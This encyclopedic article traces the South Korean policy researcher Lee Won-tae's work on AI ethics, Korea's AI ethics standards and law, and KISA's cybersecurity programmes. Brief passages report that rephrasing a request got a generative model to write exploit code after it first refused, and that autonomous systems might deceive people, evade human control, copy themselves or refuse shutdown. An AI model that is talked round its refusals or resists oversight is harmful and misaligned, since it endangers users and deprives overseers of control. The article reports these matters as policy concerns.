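# Lee Won-tae on AI ethics, trust and security policy in South Korea

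## Lee Won-tae's career and his KISDI research on ethics, algorithms and democracy

Lee Won-tae (이원태) is a South Korean policy researcher who moved from the ethics and law of artificial intelligence into cybersecurity. He chairs the Security Special Committee of the National AI Strategy Committee, the government body that sets national AI strategy and coordinates ministries. 방 (2026) identified him as chair on 30 August 2026 in *공공AX 확산, 공통 보안기준 없으면 위험*, an article for ZDNet Korea. The Strategy Committee has tracked AI's effects on hacking mainly through its security arm, according to 최 and 안 (2026) in *하정우 "미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져⋯정책 설계 넘어 성과 내야"*.

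Lee was born in 1966 and earned his master's and doctoral degrees at Sogang University in Seoul. He became a research fellow at the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a state-funded institute for research on communications and digital policy, and worked in its Intelligent Information Society Policy Center. He also held several posts outside the institute before he took any security office. Jo's *Lee Won-tae, Research Fellow at the Korea Information Society Development Institute* lists an advisory seat at the Personal Information Protection Commission, the vice presidency of the Korean Artificial Intelligence Law Society and a place on the Presidential Policy Planning Committee. Cho's *Inauguration of Lee Won-tae as President of Korea Internet & Security Agency* adds the vice presidency of the Korea Internet Ethics Association.

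In January 2021 the Ministry of Science and ICT appointed Lee the sixth president of the Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA), the public body that handles cyber incidents in the private sector and supports data protection. He took office on 9 January and served until January 2024. Jo reported that the ministry hoped the agency would strengthen its core skills as digital technology, manufacturing and services converged. This brief, which is broad for a security agency, helps explain why the ministry chose someone from a policy centre.

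### The intelligent information society

The name of Lee's centre at KISDI comes from a term that Korean officials adopted in the mid-2010s. According to Sung and Hwang (2017), whose *지능정보시대의 전망과 정책대응 방향 모색* reviews the early literature, the science ministry of the day officially defined the "intelligent information society" (지능정보사회) as one in which AI combines with the data that connected devices, cloud services and mobile networks collect, and people use the combination throughout the economy and daily life to create new value. The National Information Society Agency, another state body, emphasised efficiency, describing a society in which people and things solve problems better and the economic and social system runs at its optimum. Neither definition covers who decides what counts as value or as the optimum, which is roughly where research on ethics and democracy has to begin.

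The ministry ran an advisory council of officials and private experts from October to December 2015. In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol, and the government announced a strategy for the industry the same month. A public-private council followed in May and a cross-ministry task force in September. On 27 December 2016 the government adopted a comprehensive plan with tasks running to 2030.

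Under the motto of a human-centred society, that plan divided its work into technology, industry and society. Three of the five social tasks concerned education, employment and the welfare system. Another was to revise the law and settle the ethics by which people and machines would live together, and the last was to counter cyber threats and malfunctioning AI. The 2016 government plan therefore already covered both ethics and security, the two halves of Lee's later career, though as separate tasks.

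Sung and Hwang welcomed the plan but thought the central term was too vague to serve as a policy goal. They recalled that earlier slogans such as the "creative economy" had confused policy by being similarly vague. They also found that the government had thought hard about how AI would change industry and society, but much less about how it would change government. They counted only about six social-science papers on the subject in the academic databases, all from conference proceedings.

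Some of the early writing was more philosophical. Hwang (2016), in *Paradigms of the Intelligent Society*, described four shifts: intelligence moves outside the human head, productivity rises sharply, platforms organise society, and systems begin to organise themselves. The gains come with a danger that whole systems fail because people have lost control of the technology. Hwang regarded the shifts as value-neutral and their outcome as a matter of human choice. This view is reasonable but incomplete, because it doesn't specify which choices a ministry should make or by what procedure.

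### Lee's 2015 report and its place in the debate

In 2015 Lee published *인공지능의 규범이슈와 정책적 시사점* ("Normative Issues of Artificial Intelligence and Their Policy Implications") as number 15-07 in KISDI's Premium Report series. It appeared before the AlphaGo match, which made AI a household subject in Korea.

The record of the report comes from a footnote by Kim Yun-myung, a legal scholar at South Korea's Software Policy and Research Institute (SPRi). In *지능정보사회에 대한 규범적 논의와 법정책적 대응*, Kim (2016) set out the legal questions he thought the intelligent information society should deal with first, and there referred readers to pages 10 and 11 of Lee's report for the normative issues. He names Lee as the sole author.

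Kim's own list has three groups. "Robot rights" covers fundamental rights, legal personality and ownership of what machines create. "Safe society" covers liability for defective robots, the ethics of their decisions, the reliability of algorithms and the power to restrain a machine that breaks the law. "Governance" covers inequality and the duties of the state.

The footnote is good evidence that a jurist working on the same problem found Lee's survey of the issues useful within about a year. It does not show that Lee shared Kim's answers, some of which were bold, so it would be a mistake to attribute this list to Lee's report.

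Sung and Hwang cite a 2016 work by Lee, along with works by Kim and three others, on the ethical questions that AI raises. They write that a machine whose intelligence approaches that of the human brain raises problems of autonomy and responsibility, including how much freedom it should have and whether anyone could still control it. Their example is a self-driving car that has to rank its passenger's safety against a pedestrian's when the pedestrian steps into the road and the car is moving at high speed. They then discuss legal questions about who pays and who is punished after an accident, how to regulate automatic share trading, and whether to permit diagnosis and surgery by machine. For these they cite only Choi Eun-chang, another of the five writers. They cite Lee for the ethical problem as a whole and attribute no particular point to him, but the citation does show that by 2017 reviewers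 counted him among the handful of Korean writers on the ethics of AI.

### Algorithms, trust and public decisions

Lee took part in a debate about "algorithmic governance" in both senses of the term. It can mean that algorithms steer people and institutions, as when a portal's ranking determines which news most readers see. It can also mean the public rules that regulate such algorithms. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, is an example of the second sense because it restricts decisions about people made entirely by computers.

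Kim discussed the steering power of algorithms at some length. He said people want to trust a machine's decision because they hope it will be more objective than a human one. He thought this hope was misplaced. An algorithm is a set of instructions that people write to solve a problem, and their intentions enter it when they write the code and choose the data. If the data are biased, a system that learns from them will be biased too. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether an algorithm is objective, but the public can reasonably ask for a system that behaves consistently, so that people can predict its behaviour and the law around it stays predictable as well. He had little patience with people who distrusted an algorithm merely because it belonged to Naver, the company behind Korea's dominant search portal.

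The first half of this argument is strong and has aged well. The second half is weaker, because a ranking can be consistent while pushing one party's news down the page every day. A case in Kim's own footnotes also weakens it. Two Amazon sellers let programs set the price of the book *The Making of a Fly*, which normally cost about 40 dollars. One program kept pricing the book above the other's offer, and the price climbed past 23 million dollars. Both programs followed their rules, but nobody would call the result trustworthy. Kim conceded in another note that trust of this kind depends on human intentions and may never be absolute.

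His remedy for unreliable algorithms was also narrow, because he treated their results as a matter of fair trade in his list of legal tasks. Competition law protects rivals and customers, and the European Commission has used it against Google for favouring its own services in search. But a citizen who forms a political opinion from a slanted ranking is neither a rival nor, in the usual sense, an injured customer, so competition law is not enough to address the harm algorithms can do to democracy.

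Participation is one candidate. Kim complained that Korean statutes on information technology treat the user as someone whom the authorities protect and compensate. The state, or a company with powers from the state, makes decisions that the user simply receives. His example was the law on the content industry, which calls for guidelines to protect users but gives them hardly any basis for taking part. If this was people's legal position when dealing with human officials and companies, algorithms were likely to make it worse.

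Sung and Hwang approached the same problem from the government's side. They expected AI to change what they called the state's core functions, making policy and delivering services. They quoted a forecast that software would replace a bureaucracy built around people, and another, from the National Information Society Agency, that controlling algorithms would become a main task of an "intelligent government". They thought Korea could learn a good deal from Britain, where the Government Office for Science had proposed in 2015 to build trust by settling questions of harm, redress and responsibility through open public dialogue. Public dialogue is the only remedy in these early texts that gives people a say before the system is running, though it cannot replace a right of appeal.

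### Rewriting the law or writing guidelines

Korean writers disagreed most over how much of this should become law, and how soon. Kim wanted an in-depth legal discussion to start at once. Existing law presupposes human beings, and he argued that the discussion should go as far as considering AI in their place. He warned that if lawmakers waited until after the "singularity", the point at which machines outgrow human abilities, any response would come too late. He thought ethics could fill the gap while there was no law, but that legislation was the sensible solution in the end.

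He was clear that Korean law in 2016 gave machines no legal standing. The Civil Act grants rights and duties to living persons and to legal persons such as companies. A robot is a thing, which its owner may use or dispose of. The Ulsan District Court had already refused to extend these categories in 2004, when it ruled that a salamander could not be a party to a lawsuit. In a June 2016 report, *인공지능과 법적 쟁점*, Kim concluded that the owner of an AI system is responsible for the harm it causes in an accident, much as a pet's owner is responsible for harm the pet causes.

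Kim's bolder arguments concern what might come later. He took animal protection as a halfway model because it places duties on people without giving animals rights. If machines acquired a sense of self, he thought the legislature might well decide to grant them rights. He preferred to punish robots with fines rather than detention, which presupposes that a robot has its own assets, and his list of tasks includes recognising such assets. He proposed a shutdown switch but then doubted it, since a machine able to judge for itself might refuse to be switched off. That doubt led him back to ethics in the design stage. He also suggested a basic income for workers displaced by machines, alongside a tax on robots.

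Much of this depends on a machine with a will of its own, which Kim agreed did not exist. The questions that were already pressing in 2016, such as who pays for an accident or what a portal owes its readers, can be answered without deciding whether a robot is a person. Debating robot personhood may draw attention away from them. Kim seems to have shared some of this concern. In a law journal article that same year, he warned that legislating ahead of a technology can harm legal certainty and hold back development, and he recommended a flexible response through policy (Kim, 2016). Together, his two articles make a case for preparing new law early but waiting to pass it.

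Kim's own institute, SPRi, stated the cautious view more plainly. Its *지능정보사회 대응을 위한 법제도 조사연구* (2017) judged it much too early to regulate AI by statute. The government already had the legal basis it needed to promote the industry, and people in the field had already identified the specific legal obstacles and proposed solutions. But Korea lacked a concrete policy to protect human dignity and safety. The researchers therefore drafted about twenty articles of non-binding ethical guidance for those who research, design, make, manage or use AI. They did not expect guidance to be enough on its own, so they also proposed a national AI ethics committee, committees inside individual institutions, and an international regime.

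They could learn from Korea's own failed attempt to write a charter of robot ethics. The government began the work in 2007 and hoped to propose the charter to the world at an international engineering conference. SPRi blamed the failure on officials, who led the work themselves and dismissed expert advice, and on poor cooperation between engineers, social scientists and policymakers. Soft rules such as a charter don't need a vote in parliament, but they are still difficult because people have to write them together and then act on them.

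Kim's footnote does not show how far Lee would have agreed with him about new law, but Lee's institute, KISDI, and the Ministry of Science and ICT began with guidelines. In December 2020, a few weeks before Lee left for KISA, they issued non-binding national AI ethics standards.

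## The 2020 national AI ethics standards and the choice between self-regulation and law

The standards carried out a task set by the government's 2019 national AI strategy, which called for a code of AI ethics and a curriculum to teach it, according to the OECD's *Human-Centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics*. KISDI had already published a set of AI ethics principles with the Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator, in November 2019, as the law firm Shin & Kim (2020) noted.

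### How the ministry and KISDI wrote the standards

In April 2020 the Ministry of Science and ICT set up a research group of AI ethics specialists. The group compared Korean and foreign principles, related them to debates in moral philosophy and wrote a draft. The ministry then spent three months consulting academics, companies and civic groups, according to its press release of 23 December 2020, which includes the official text. It published the draft with KISDI on 27 November and held a public hearing on 7 December. Citizens could also e-mail comments to KISDI until 15 December, as Jo reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines*. On 23 December the ministry and KISDI took the final text to a full meeting of the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

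The ministry had evidently learned from the failed charter of robot ethics, when officials dismissed expert advice. This time experts had months to comment, but the public had less than three weeks. The text was final eight days after the public deadline, which left little time for substantive changes.

Lee was still a research fellow at KISDI when it helped to draft the standards, but his own share in the work, if he had one, is unknown. The ministry credited KISDI and the research group but named neither the group's members nor Lee. When the ministry and KISDI held a seminar on AI ethics policy in February 2021, KISDI's speaker was Moon Jung-wook, the director of the policy centre where Lee had worked, according to Asia Economy's *"Seeking Human-Centered AI"*. Lee had left for KISA by then.

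For the same reason, the standards are a poor guide to Lee's views on regulation. He knew about the binding alternative, because in 2016 he wrote a KISDI report on how the European Union regulates algorithms and the implications for Korean policy. In August 2026 he called for common security standards for AI in government, but that covers only one field and leaves open whether he would generally put ethics guidelines, self-regulation or statute first. Any claim that he changed his mind between 2016 and 2026 would be a guess.

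### Three principles and ten requirements

The highest value in the standards is "humanity", which means that AI should be useful to people and also preserve and cultivate human character. Three principles follow from this. Under the principle of human dignity, people have a value that no machine can replace, and they may develop and use AI only to the extent that it does not harm life or mental or physical health. Under the principle of the public good, society should pursue the well-being of as many people as possible and provide access for groups that an intelligent information society tends to leave behind. Under the third principle, that technology should fit its purpose, AI is a tool for human life, and the means people use to pursue that purpose must be ethical too.

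Ten requirements apply the principles over the whole life of an AI system:

- guaranteeing human rights
- protecting privacy
- respecting diversity
- doing no harm
- serving the public
- solidarity, including with future generations
- managing data
- accountability
- safety
- transparency

An appendix addresses robot personhood, a question Kim Yun-myung had considered in 2016. It states that the standards do not assume a self-conscious AI or treat AI as an independent person. Legal personality for AI was still among the topics in a roadmap of 30 tasks for AI law and regulation, which ministers were due to adopt on 24 December, one day after the standards.

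The transparency requirement recurs in every later text and has two parts. Developers and providers should try to raise transparency and explainability to a level that suits the situation, taking account of conflicts with other principles. Anyone who offers an AI-based product or service must also disclose beforehand how it uses AI and what risks may arise.

Suppose a company builds and sells a program that screens job applications for employers. Under the first part, its engineers should try to make the program's rankings explainable. Under the second, the company should warn of known weaknesses, such as the program having learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men. So far the advice is clear and useful.

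But the drafters didn't specify who should receive the notice. The employer is the customer, so the applicant, who has more to lose, may never learn that a program was involved. The drafters also didn't decide how much explanation is suitable. The company might withhold details to protect earlier applicants' personal data and cite the privacy requirement in its defence. The drafters deliberately didn't rank the principles, and recommended that the people affected reach a compromise through continuing discussion. That approach makes sense for academic debate, but a rejected applicant needs someone to complain to, and the standards don't provide anyone.

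### The case for voluntary standards and the Iruda affair

The ministry called the standards a moral norm and a form of self-regulation rather than a binding law or guideline. It chose this form partly because each field can build detailed rules on a general text, and the government can revise it as technology and society change. Minister Choi Ki-young called the standards a starting point for public debate. The drafters also wanted to avoid holding back research or placing unfair burdens on companies that seek a legitimate profit. The ministry repeated this point before the February 2021 seminar, saying that ethical issues should not hinder an industry still in its growth stage.

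The economic reason for self-regulation is weaker than it looks, because companies wanted some questions settled by law. A voluntary code can't determine whether a company will have to pay for an accident. In a 2020 survey by the Korea Development Institute, a state economic research body, companies most often named legal responsibility for an AI's decisions or actions as their concern about AI (23.1 per cent), followed by wrong decisions (21.6 per cent) and weak security (19 per cent).

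The obvious objection to the standards is that nobody can enforce them. A developer who ignores all ten requirements faces no penalty and avoids the costs that careful competitors bear.

The standards faced a test almost immediately when, in December 2020, the month the ministry finished them, the start-up Scatter Lab released Iruda (이루다), a chatbot for casual conversation. The company had raised 5 billion won from SoftBank, and *Forbes* had put its chief executive on a list of young leaders. Iruda made hateful remarks about sexual minorities, and some users sexually harassed it. There were also signs that the company had violated people's privacy in collecting data and training the system. Amid public controversy, Scatter Lab suspended the service about a month after its release.

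The affair is not a fair test of the standards' deterrent effect, because they were only weeks old and the ministry had not yet written its promised checklists for developers. A defender of self-regulation could add that the company closed the service without an order from the state. But it did so after the harm and under public pressure, and nothing suggests that the standards played a part.

The affair is more useful as a test of what each kind of rule can do. The standards covered everything that went wrong, since privacy, diversity and data management are all among the ten requirements. In April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission, the data protection authority, imposed financial penalties on Scatter Lab, which it could do because a statute protects personal data. The requirement to respect diversity gave no authority comparable power over the chatbot's insults, so the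 pressure on the company there came from the risk to its reputation.

### The trustworthy AI strategy of May 2021

The government drew a mixed lesson. On 13 May 2021 it issued 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략, a strategy for trustworthy AI, and cited Iruda among its motives. The ministries defined AI trustworthiness (신뢰성) as a set of requirements for dealing with AI's risks and technical limits and for preventing side effects as its use spreads. They named five main components:

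- safety: the system's actions don't harm people or the environment
- explainability: people can understand the grounds for a result, or trace them after a failure
- transparency: users can know and inspect how the system works
- robustness: the system keeps performing as intended under interference or extreme conditions
- fairness: its conclusions don't discriminate against particular groups

An engineer can check these more easily than "solidarity" or "the public good". The ministries described trustworthiness as the core requirement for putting the 2020 standards into practice, and much of the strategy sets out how to check it. Developers would first get a guidebook with technical requirements. A verification system would follow, with tests such as feeding a model random combinations of data or rare but dangerous scenarios. Products that passed could earn a certificate.

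At first, certification was to be voluntary and run by industry associations. The ministries argued that the market was young, that products differed too much for one scheme and that companies were already regulating themselves. Kakao, which runs Korea's main messaging app, had published a charter for its algorithms in 2018, and Naver followed with an AI code in February 2021. To encourage certification, the government would consider giving certificate holders advantages in public procurement. It would look into a state certificate only for fields such as medicine and transport, where failures can injure people.

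An illustration in the strategy shows how the ministries graded risk. Of five sample safety checks, a self-driving car needs all five, while a chatbot needs only the exclusion of abnormal data from training. This grading is reasonable for physical safety, but a scale based on accidents is poorly suited to harms like those of Iruda, a chatbot that had just caused a national scandal without injuring anyone. The ministries partly made up for this by choosing chatbots and smart speakers for the first certification trials, because they expected ethical problems there.

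The strategy also took first steps toward binding law. The government would define a category of high-risk AI and require providers to tell people before a service begins that it uses such a system. Stronger rights (to refuse the service, demand an explanation and object to the result) were left for medium- and long-term review. In January 2021 the government had announced a separate amendment to the data protection law to deal with automated decisions. The strategy would have brought the job applicant a real but modest gain, because the provider would have had to disclose its use of the system but not explain the result.

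Public opinion gave the government some room to go further. In a December 2020 survey of 456 citizens, only 55, or 12 per cent, would let AI make an important personal decision. According to the ministries, respondents also thought that safe development needed regulation and that regulation did not hold technology back. The sample was small, but the results count against the idea that regulation and public acceptance of AI conflict.

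### From checklists to the AI Basic Act

Under the strategy, KISDI kept responsibility for the ethics work, which consisted of practical measures, checklists and teaching. In 2022 it worked with the ministry to draft a self-assessment checklist for applying the 2020 standards, and the Telecommunications Technology Association drafted a development guide for trustworthy AI. *Evolution of Norms for a Trustworthy AI Society*, by Lim, Seo and Kwon, described other countries making the same move from declarations of principle to practical guides and codes. A checklist helps only developers who want to comply but don't know how.

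By 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the argument had moved to the National Assembly. The Assembly's research service discussed legislation on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in *인공지능의 FATE*, a July 2023 brief in 이슈와 논점. The brief cited an international database in which the number of AI incidents and controversies rose from 10 in 2012 to 260 in 2021. The count meant that lawmakers could no longer treat the harms as hypothetical, but it partly reflects wider use and closer attention, so it can't show that each system became more dangerous.

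South Korea enacted the AI Basic Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. 전수봉 (2025), writing for the Center for Free Enterprise, a free-market think tank, called it the second basic law on AI in the world after the European Union's. The Act combines measures to promote the industry with rules to build trust in it, and Koreans argued over which of the two carried more weight. Companies welcomed the greater certainty and the promise of support, but worried about the vague scope of "high-impact AI", the Act's category for systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights.

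Kim Se-jin and Hodan Omaar (2025) criticized the Act more sharply in *통합적 접근의 명암*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. They praised its provisions on data infrastructure, talent and industrial clusters as a possible model for other countries. But they thought its regulatory part misdiagnosed the risks, especially in the threshold based on computing power, the labels disclosing AI use and the process for designating systems as high-impact. In their view, these duties produce paperwork without making companies more accountable, and they wanted the Assembly to amend the Act's structure.

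This criticism is partly right, since a company can label a hiring program correctly and still reject good candidates for bad reasons. But it applies at least as much to voluntary checklists, which also record procedures and which a company may decline to fill in. Kim and Omaar also undervalue labels as a way to tell people that an automated decision took place, which people need to know before they can challenge it.

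Lee was running KISA while much of this debate went on, but that is no evidence that he shaped the Act.

### The ethics principles of August 2026

The Act itself provides for ethics principles in Article 27, and on 21 August 2026 the government issued 대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙 ("AI Ethics Principles of the Republic of Korea") under that article. The ministry and KISDI had presented a draft on 28 May. Digital Today reported that ministries, agencies and individual sectors had by then produced so many guidelines of their own that people could no longer tell how they related to one another. The new principles are meant to be the common base for all of them.

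The principles keep much of the 2020 standards. Human dignity and the public good are still at the top, with privacy, accountability, safety and transparency below them. The government again set no order of priority for cases where principles conflict. Compliance is still voluntary, and the principles do not replace any law.

The sustainability of humanity, which covers the environment and future generations, replaces technology fit for its purpose as the third top value. The old idea remains in a lower-level principle of reliability, under which AI should work within its intended purpose and the permissions people have given it. Seven principles replace the ten requirements. Human rights, solidarity and data management no longer have separate headings, though much of their content appears under others. The principle of fairness and inclusiveness now covers bias and access, which were part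 of the old requirement on diversity. The principle of human-centredness adds a warning against relying too much on AI.

The drafters also filled some of the gaps in the 2020 standards. They defined "affected persons", such as the rejected applicant, separately from users, and the explanatory notes on transparency say both groups should be able to know that AI is in use. The accountability principle now includes effective redress for people who suffer harm, and it assigns more responsibility to those with more power and resources. The notes divide the work among suppliers, users, and government and society. Suppliers, for instance, should give people who are harmed a procedure for seeking help quickly.

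The treatment of AI's capabilities changed more. The 2020 standards set aside machines that think for themselves. The 2026 document does not bring back robot personhood, but it warns that more autonomous systems might deliberately deceive people, evade human control or copy themselves without anyone intending it. It calls for monitoring these risks and preparing ways to prevent or limit them.

The principles alone do not give the applicant a claim she could take to court. The government wrote that the explanatory notes should not be read as adding new duties.

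Industry was still wary. Cho Chang-won (2026), in *AI Ethics and the 'Free Lunch'*, wrote that the principles could become the basis for company checklists and influence later changes to the law, although he considered them softer than they seemed. Financial News' *AI Ethics Announcement* (2026) accepted the need for regulation as long as it did not stifle innovation. The concern about checklists has a basis in the text, since the government has announced a self-assessment checklist to go with the principles. Shin & Kim had similarly advised companies in December 2020 to pay attention to the standards, although they were voluntary, because they set the direction for AI development nationwide.

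## AI and cybersecurity policy during Lee's KISA presidency, 2021 to 2024

An executive recommendation committee recommended Lee for the KISA presidency and the science minister proposed him, Jo reported. Lee presented his programme at the agency's headquarters in Naju on 11 January 2021. He promised a digital safety net, safe use and protection of personal data, stronger national digital competitiveness and transparent management, according to Cho, and told staff that KISA had to earn the public's trust and support. The reported aims did not include AI, although it could serve several of them. A safety net can use AI to spot attacks, and anyone who trains a model needs rules for personal data, but Lee did not make those connections in public until May.

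### "Hyper Security+X"

On 21 May 2021 Lee held a press briefing in Seoul on KISA's future. According to Koo in *Korea Internet & Security Agency, "Strengthening Public-Private Cooperation"*, the agency had until then mostly detected and responded to attacks after they happened, and Lee wanted it to cover everything from blocking threats in advance to recovering from the damage. He called his model "Hyper Security+X". It combined "cyber immunity", which organisations acquire by building security into their ordinary work; "cyber resilience", the ability to recover quickly; and "cyber foresight", the prediction of attacks with AI and other new technologies.

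Of these, only foresight needs AI by definition, and it is the hardest to deliver. A model trained on old malware can flag a new file that resembles it. Predicting who will attack next month, and how, is harder because attackers change their methods once a defence works. Immunity and resilience depend much more on backups, budgets and trained staff than on AI.

Most of Lee's concrete promises were similarly ordinary. He said KISA would check citizens' computers and connected devices remotely, work with telecom companies to find flaws in mobile apps, and extend its response services from the capital area to small companies in the regions. For AI, he said the agency would greatly expand its collection of threat information during 2021, sort it by sector, and improve its analysis with intelligent technologies by 2022.

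### The threat-sharing system and its upgrade

Much of that information would pass through the Cyber Threat Analysis and Sharing system (C-TAS), which KISA had run since August 2014. KISA, a public agency, collects the reports, analyses them and sends out the results, whereas in some other schemes security teams exchange information as equals or a private company runs the exchange. *KOSIGN*, a paper on a separate scheme for security products, reports that in 2016 KISA shared 36 types of information through C-TAS, including fraudulent domains, malicious files and vulnerabilities. The format was KISA's own, and members' computers could fetch and read the data automatically.

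If an antivirus company finds a file that sends stolen passwords to an unfamiliar server, it can report the file and the server's address to KISA, which analyses them and warns the other members. A bank can then block the address before any of its employees opens the file, provided the company reported it quickly. A rival antivirus company can extract the file's features to update its own product. *Measures to Spread Domestic Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Yoon, Huh and colleagues, 2023) describes both uses.

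Members had been getting comprehensive information about past threats, but Lee wanted to change that and promised them the results of big-data analysis. He also announced a "Cybersecurity Alliance" of more than 60 companies, including data-centre operators, and described it as an expanded version of C-TAS.

In December 2021 KISA turned C-TAS into an open system. It began sending different information to security engineers and managers, according to their jobs, and issuing urgent warnings by text message or messaging app. These changes were less ambitious than "cyber foresight", but they probably mattered more to small companies with no analyst to read a data feed.

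Membership grew about nineteenfold, from 112 companies in June 2016 to 2,161 at the end of 2022, while the number of shared items only roughly doubled, from 201 million to about 425 million. This suggests that most new members joined to receive warnings and had few to contribute. The arrangement helps small manufacturers but does less for Lee's AI plans, which needed more and better data. Lee ran KISA for only the last two of those six and a half years, so the figures don't show how much of the growth was due to him.

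Yoon and colleagues explain why companies hesitate to share information about cyberattacks. A company that reports an attack may reveal its weaknesses and harm its reputation. Firms that monitor other companies' networks fear that clients will sue them for passing on sensitive data, and a threat report can contain details that identify a person. Recipients often have to convert the data before their own systems can use it, and the volume makes it hard to find what they need. The researchers concluded that users noticed hardly any improvement in their ability to respond to attacks.

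To address the legal problem, the researchers suggested a special law overriding parts of the data protection law, an amendment to the security industry law, or broader sharing rules in a national cybersecurity bill that the lawmaker Kim Byung-kee had proposed in November 2021. For small companies, they suggested that the state pay 90 per cent of the cost of network security equipment, and that a monitoring firm watch the company's network free of charge in return for the use of the company's threat data. This could work, but a company that can't otherwise afford protection would find it hard to refuse, so the anonymity guarantee the researchers also wanted would have to be in place first.

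C-TAS also covered only part of the country's defences. The National Intelligence Service (NIS) ran a separate system for the state, and 326 public institutions and 153 companies belonged to its information-sharing network at the start of 2023. The Financial Security Institute ran another for suspicious transactions. In 2022 its 97 participating firms shared 184 reports and prevented losses of about 10.4 billion won. The losses prevented are a more useful measure than C-TAS's 425 million items, which show how much information was in circulation but not how many attacks it stopped.

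### Data for defensive AI

KISA took steps to help companies use AI for defence. In June 2021 it released data on malware features, the measurable properties that a model can learn to recognise, in six categories. The release was meant to make it easier for companies to apply AI to their own security, according to Jo in *KISA Releases 'Malware Feature Information' to the Public*. The following month KISA launched a project to build a dataset of 800 million items on malware and security incidents, as Cha reported in *KISA Builds 800 Million Dataset Based on AI Security Core Technologies*. The project was part of a cyber defence strategy that KISA shared with the science ministry. Experts from government and industry were to collect and check the data before opening it to others.

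This was a sensible job for a public agency. Yoon and colleagues cite a survey in which almost nine in ten of South Korea's 1,283 information and physical security companies had fewer than 100 employees, and few firms of that size could gather so many samples alone. Attackers can also study the published features and learn what to disguise, but a dataset that only KISA could use would have done little for the industry.

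### The 2023 agreement and the meaning of "AI security"

"AI security" can mean using AI to defend computer systems, protecting AI systems from attack, or countering attackers who use AI. A bank does the first when it buys an AI program to spot intruders, and the second when it tests whether outsiders can trick its chatbot into revealing customer data. These two tasks need different skills and products.

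On 11 May 2023, KISA and the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association signed a memorandum of understanding to promote the "AI security industry". Lee attended the ceremony in Seoul. The two organizations agreed to develop Korean AI security technology, find and strengthen promising companies, attract investment, and help those companies win reference customers and make contacts abroad. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Internet Promotion Agency and Artificial Intelligence Association Collaborate*, the stated reason was that Korean products needed early support to compete with more advanced foreign rivals.

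The context suggests that the announcement meant using AI for defence, since it treated security as another field, like finance or robotics, in which companies were applying the technology. KISA's classification of AI security technology, which the law firm Hwawoo (2023) reproduced in a newsletter, has the same emphasis and covers detecting threats, analysing malware, and searching for vulnerabilities, including through simulated attacks. By 2026 the search for vulnerabilities had become urgent enough for the government to plan a centre at KISA to manage them, The Asia Business Daily reported.

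During this period, the Korean security company Igloo offered a detection model that worked with ChatGPT to explain the criteria behind the AI's judgements, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Cyber Attack Detection to Voice Phishing Prevention*. Such explanations help analysts decide whether an alarm deserves attention. They also provide the explainability that the government had made part of AI trustworthiness in 2021, although a chatbot's fluent explanation can still be wrong.

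The agreement's reported terms include no budget, target or deadline, so they offer no way to check whether Korean security companies benefited from it. The agreement is best read as a sign that in 2023 KISA still prioritized helping Korean firms build and sell defensive AI.

### Generative AI

ChatGPT drew more attention to how attackers could use AI. At a forum that the science ministry held on 13 June 2023, Lee Sang-geun, a professor at Korea University, said a generative model at first refuses to write code that exploits a flaw, but writes the code and explains how it works if the user rephrases the request. Kim Jung-hee, KISA's director of future policy research, told the forum that generative AI had made hacking skills much easier to acquire, The Asia Business Daily reported.

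Other experts considered AI-written hacking programs still fairly crude in June 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI hackers are coming... Writing malware and crafting phishing emails*, but the head of one company found GPT-4 markedly more accurate at hacking than GPT-3.5 and expected AI to carry out threatening attacks if progress continued at that rate. In December 2023 the ministry, KISA and a group of security companies predicted that attacks using generative AI would increase in 2024. They also warned that state-backed hackers might target the South Korean general election and the American presidential election, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Generative AI Security Threats Next Year* (2023).

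Attacks on AI systems themselves received less attention, though the danger was known. At the June forum, Professor Lee also mentioned reports that people could extract names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses from the data used to train GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. A month earlier, KISA had said it would work with the Personal Information Protection Commission on measures to protect personal data in the age of ChatGPT and announce them by the end of June, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KISA "Measures to Address AI Personal Data Threats from ChatGPT"*. Such measures protect people whose data a model has absorbed, but don't necessarily protect the model itself from tampering.

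These warnings and plans came from KISA's staff and partners, so they are weak evidence of what Lee himself thought about generative AI. His clearest statements on AI and security as KISA's president date from May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT was released, and they stress the use of AI for defence. He spoke then of increasingly varied threats but did not mention that attackers could also use AI.

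### Assessments of Lee's term

KISA delivered the open version of C-TAS and the malware data within Lee's first year. It also started the large dataset and signed the agreement with the AI association. The record on prediction falls short of the promise. In late 2023 Yoon and colleagues still wrote that a larger pool of threat data might make attack-forecasting models possible, and they listed AI monitoring suited to each organisation among the tasks ahead. They were proposing policy and did not audit KISA, so the agency may have had tools they did not discuss. But if "cyber foresight" had reached ordinary C-TAS members by then, researchers studying the system would probably have mentioned it.

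Lee had also promised to train more security specialists. The shortage was still severe in April 2023, after a disruption to the telecom company LG Uplus's network had interrupted card payments in shops. Lee Dong-beom, chair of the Korea Information Security Industry Association, said big technology companies were attracting much of the available staff, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Making Malware in 1 Minute with ChatGPT*. KISA could fund courses but had little control over what large employers paid.

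Some criticism of KISA predates Lee Won-tae's presidency. Yoon's *Assemblyman Yongbin Lee* reports that in October 2020 the lawmaker Lee Yong-bin used documents from a National Assembly audit to show that the four dispute mediation committees based at KISA met irregularly and did not properly publish their rules and minutes. Lee Won-tae's promise of transparent management three months later was relevant to this problem, but it is unclear whether he fixed it.

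The sharpest political dispute to involve KISA during Lee's term concerned election security. For two months from July 2023, KISA and the NIS tested the National Election Commission's systems. In October, the NIS announced that intruders could easily enter the commission's internal network and vote management system, even from the internet. Lawmakers from the opposition Democratic Party attacked the NIS for publishing the results on the eve of a by-election in Seoul, while the NIS criticised the commission's management of ballots, according to *Rival parties clash over alleged hacking vulnerabilities in election watchdog*. Neither complaint was aimed at KISA, but the episode shows how little control the agency had over the public trust Lee had asked it to earn, because the NIS chose when to announce the findings and voters heard about them during a party dispute.

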